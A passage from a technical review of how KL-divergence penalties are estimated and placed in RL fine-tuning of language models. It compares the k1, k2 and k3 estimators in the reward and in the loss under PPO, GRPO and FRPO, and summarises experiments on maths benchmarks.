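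average of [ sum over t of ∇K(s_t) ]  +  average of [ sum over t of ∇ln π(y_t|s_t) × ( K(s_{t+1}) + … + K(s_T) ) ]

The left part is each token's own divergence. The right part is each token's effect on the divergences that come after it. Earlier divergences don't appear, because a token can't change the text before it. With sampled log-ratios in place of K, the whole gradient becomes

average of [ sum over t of ∇ln π(y_t|s_t) × ( δ_t + δ_{t+1} + … + δ_T ) ]

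Putting the KL penalty in the reward, as PPO does, gives the full gradient of the sequence-level KL divergence, because the reward that follows each token includes all the later log-ratios. Differentiating a loss that sums the divergence at each token omits the effect of each token on later divergences. Tang and Munos (2025) call this a partial gradient at best in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

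The part of the penalty that a token-level loss leaves out can be large. Suppose a model can open a proof in two ways, and the reference model gives both the same probability. The text after one opening diverges from the reference by a total of 5, and the text after the other by 15. With β = 0.05, the penalties differ by 0.5, which is half the reward for a correct answer if correct answers score 1. A token-level loss does not include this difference when updating the probability of each opening.

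We can read the two-step example as a text of one or two tokens. Training with the token-level loss then produces the policy-only agent, which prefers to go right, while training with the full gradient produces the target-penalty agent, which prefers to go left.

The full gradient also favours shorter responses. A further 1,000 tokens with an average divergence of 0.01 would add 0.5 to the penalty at β = 0.05. This may be welcome if the model rambles, but it also discourages the model from checking its work. Zhao and colleagues argue that the penalty restrains the writing of a solution much more than the decision to accept it or try again, because an attempt may contain hundreds of tokens while the decision takes only a few. But with KL in the reward, a decision to try again also incurs the penalties of the whole new attempt. It avoids them only if the penalty is in a token-level loss.

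### Three estimators in two places

Calculating K(s) exactly requires a sum over the whole vocabulary, so most programs estimate it from the one token that the model sampled. John Schulman described three estimators in a 2020 blog post:

k1 = δ

k2 = ½ δ²

k3 = exp(−δ) − 1 + δ

If the tokens come from the current policy, k1 and k3 both average to exactly the KL divergence. k2 doesn't, but its average is close when the two policies are similar. GRPO uses k3, which usually varies less than k1 and is never negative, whereas k1 is often negative for a single token.

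An accurate estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient. The estimate's average depends on the policy through both its value for each token and how often the model samples that token. When the estimate is in the loss, the program differentiates it directly, which accounts only for the change in its value. When it is in the reward, the program treats it as a fixed number and multiplies ∇ln π(y_t|s_t) by it, so the gradient includes only the change in sampling. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comedy of Estimators* that adding the estimate in both places gives the correct gradient.

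Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens. The reference gives each a probability of 50%, and training has moved the policy to 10% and 90%. The KL divergence is 0.368. For the 10% token, k1 is −1.61, k2 is 1.30 and k3 is 2.39. For the 90% token, they are 0.59, 0.17 and 0.14. A KL penalty should push the 10% token's probability back up. The table gives the average push that each combination applies to that token's log-odds per unit of β. The correct value is +0.198.

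| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | +0.198 | 0 |
| k2 | −0.101 | +0.198 |
| k3 | −0.202 | +0.400 |

k1 in the reward is correct. In the loss, its derivative is just ∇ln π, which always averages to zero over the policy's own tokens. This term adds noise to the training and no penalty at all, however large β is.

k3 in the reward pushes the wrong way. The policy has made the 10% token too rare, so the penalty ought to favour it, as the negative k1 does. But k3 is positive for any departure, in either direction, and it is largest for this token. The update therefore makes the token even rarer. In general, the update lowers the difference KL(π ‖ μ) − KL(μ ‖ π). This difference has no lower limit, because KL(μ ‖ π) keeps growing as the policy abandons tokens that the reference uses. k2 in the reward also pushes the wrong way here.

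k3 in the loss pushes the right way with the wrong strength, because it follows the gradient of KL(μ ‖ π) at each state. Both divergences are zero when the policies agree, but they strike different compromises with reward. Tang and Munos note that the result has the form that Grill, Altché and colleagues found in AlphaZero's search. The push on a token's log-odds is simply the difference between its two probabilities, so it can never exceed 1, even for a token that the reference almost never uses. GRPO's usual penalty is therefore much weaker than a true KL penalty against new and unlikely tokens, and stronger against dropping familiar ones.

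k2 in the loss gives exactly the right gradient for a token's own divergence, since the derivative of ½δ² is δ∇ln π. If the program squares each token's log-ratio separately, the effect on later tokens is still missing. If it squares the sum for the whole response, the derivative is

( δ_1 + … + δ_T ) × ∇ln π(whole response)

which averages to the full gradient. The training library verl has an option that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. This option corrects the estimator without restoring the later divergences.

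The analysis above assumes that the current model generates the responses. In practice, an older copy often generates them, and then none of these combinations gives an unbiased gradient without a further correction.

### What happened when researchers tried them

Tang and Munos tested the estimators on small problems where they could calculate the best policy. When they tried only to reduce the divergence, it grew with k1 in the loss, probably because the noise moved the policy at random. When they added a reward, training with k3 in the loss settled on a different policy from the intended one, even with larger samples. They found these losses in two open-source libraries, TRL and Open Instruct, and in the published pseudocode of GRPO and its successors.

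Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both places on full-sized language models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 maths problems, with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The model wrote five responses to each problem, and each response's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other four.

With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at some coefficients for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the size of the bias and the variance. Much of the bias probably comes from the penalty pushing in the wrong direction.

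The remaining two combinations trained stably, and k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. The table gives the average relative improvement for k1 in the reward at β = 0.05. The science questions cover university physics, chemistry and biology, which were not part of the training.

| Model | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

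This is good evidence for choosing k1 in the reward over GRPO's default, but it doesn't show that the later divergences explain k1's lead. The two versions differ in both the placement of the penalty and the direction of the KL divergence. A run with k2 in the loss at each token would have separated these two differences, but Shah and colleagues left k2 out. The same coefficient also doesn't keep the model equally close to the reference in both versions. Models with k3 in the loss stayed closer, as measured by KL(μ ‖ π), and smaller coefficients generally scored higher, so some of k1's lead may come from constraining the model less.

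Shah and colleagues also tested adding each estimator to both the reward and the loss, which makes k3 unbiased too. Every unbiased version did better than using k3 only in the loss. Using k1 in the reward alone worked best on maths, and using k3 in both places worked best on the other subjects. This makes it less likely that the result comes from a peculiarity of k1.

The penalty helped more clearly when the responses came from older copies of the model. This is common in large training runs, where some machines generate responses while others update the model to save time. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, with β = 0.005 and responses up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, and both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilised it. But when they trained the same model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, using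 responses from the current model, the run with no KL penalty did best.

### Does KL in the reward make training noisier?

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, give a reason to keep the penalty out of the reward. Let S be a response's reward, K its estimated divergence and N the number of responses in a group. If the advantage is the penalised reward minus the group's average, including the penalty changes the variance of the advantage by

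( 1 − 1/N ) × [ β² Var(K) − 2β Cov(S, K) ]

They say the covariance is usually close to zero, in which case the penalty always adds variance. This makes the advantages noisier, and so the updates too. They therefore use KL only in the loss.

The size of the effect depends on whether K is summed over a response or averaged per token. Suppose half the responses are correct, so the variance of the reward is 0.25. If the sum has a standard deviation of 5 and β is 0.05, the penalty adds 0.0625 to the variance, a quarter of the original, before the factor for group size. Chen and colleagues define K as the average per token. For 1,000-token responses, that average would have a standard deviation of 0.005. At the same β, both the added variance and the penalty itself would be negligible.

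The assumption about the covariance is also doubtful once training has progressed. Training raises the probability of responses that earn high rewards, so those responses should have higher log-ratios. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the reward minus β times the summed log-ratio is the same for every response to a question. The penalised advantages are then all zero, so including the penalty removes the variance completely. The argument in *ARES* may hold earlier in training, but its ablations don't test this because they vary the strength of the KL loss and not its placement.

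Putting the KL penalty in the reward causes a more specific problem in GRPO, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight responses to a question are correct. Their rewards are equal, so GRPO normally learns nothing from them. If we subtract the penalty first, the rewards differ slightly. With β = 0.01 and summed log-ratios that have a standard deviation of 2, the penalised rewards have a standard deviation of 0.02. Dividing by 0.02 makes these differences as large as the usual gap between right and wrong answers. β cancels out in the division, so a smaller β wouldn't help.

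### Restoring the later divergences to GRPO

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem more generally. It shows that GRPO's division makes the algorithm maximise 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the probability that the model answers a question correctly. The slope of this function is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01, so GRPO gives more weight to improvements on questions that the model rarely gets right. The division also rescales any penalty applied before it, so the penalty's strength varies from question to question.

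Their method, FRPO, calculates GRPO's advantage from the reward alone and subtracts the penalty afterwards:

advantage of token t = ( reward − group average ) / ( group standard deviation ) − β × ( δ_t + δ_{t+1} + … + δ_T )

This restores the full gradient of the KL term without a critic. The log-ratios are already available from the sampled responses, so the change takes about ten lines of code.

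Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 12,000 maths problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Method | 1.7B | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.2 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| GRPO, no KL | 49.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| GRPO, KL in the loss | 50.9 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| GRPO, KL in the reward | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
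| FRPO | 52.2 | 66.6 | 72.6 |

FRPO beat GRPO without KL at all three sizes. It beat KL in the loss by a large margin for the 30B model and a small one for the 1.7B model, but was slightly behind for the 4B model. The published standard deviations come from resampling the answers, so they don't include differences between training runs. Counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds also favours models that give varied answers, and FRPO kept more variety than KL in the loss did.

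Training collapsed for all three of these models when the KL penalty was in the reward, yet that placement worked best in the experiments by Shah and colleagues. The difference is probably due to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Shah and colleagues used advantages that subtract an average but don't divide by anything, so the penalty kept its intended size. PPO, which uses a critic, doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation either. KL in the reward therefore seems safe with these methods but not with standard GRPO, where the penalty should be added after the division.

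### Training with no KL term

For training on human preferences, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still describes PPO with a KL penalty in the reward. For reasoning tasks with a verifier, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes the usual form of GRPO, which puts the KL penalty in the loss. But many reasoning projects now omit the penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *AgentMath* (2025) both drop it to encourage exploration, and *AgentMath* follows DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, in doing so. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) drops it for simplicity and to save the memory needed for a copy of the reference model.

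There is a good argument for dropping the KL penalty when the reward comes from a reliable verifier. Such a verifier accepts correct answers however unusual their wording, so the model can't gain much by exploiting errors in the reward. The penalty may still help to preserve the model's other abilities, and the science scores reported by Shah and colleagues suggest that how the penalty is applied can affect those abilities.

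Dropping the KL penalty isn't always safe, however. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty collapsed on tasks that give a reward only at the end, and its error rate rose during training. The penalty compared the model with the recent copy that wrote the responses, so it limited the size of each update rather than the total change from the initial model.

Updating the reference during training is a compromise between a fixed reference and none. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of training with coefficient β, each using the previous round's policy as its reference, give the same policy as a single round with coefficient β/k if every round reaches its optimum. In its experiments, the two approaches reached similar reward model scores, but the true reward was significantly higher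 with repeated updates, so the result also depends on the path training takes.

### A comparison that would settle the choice

The cleanest test would compare k2 in the loss at each token with the sum of later log-ratios that FRPO uses. On fresh responses, both give a correct gradient for each token's own divergence, so they differ only in whether they include later tokens' divergences. Runs with k3 in the loss would show how much the choice of estimator matters, and runs with no penalty would show whether any penalty helps. All the runs should calculate the advantage from the reward in the same way and add any penalty afterwards.

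The experimenters would need to try several coefficients for each version and compare models at equal total divergence from the reference, since the same coefficient doesn't restrain both versions equally. They should also repeat each training run with several seeds and report response lengths, in case the full penalty works mainly by shortening responses. If the later divergences matter for their own sake, the gap between the two versions should grow as responses get longer.

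The test should include a learned reward model as well as a verifier, with human ratings or a better reward model as the final measure. Shah et al. and Yao et al. used only tasks with verifiable answers. The case for counting later divergences is stronger with a reward model, because an early token can lead to text unlike anything the reward model was trained to score.
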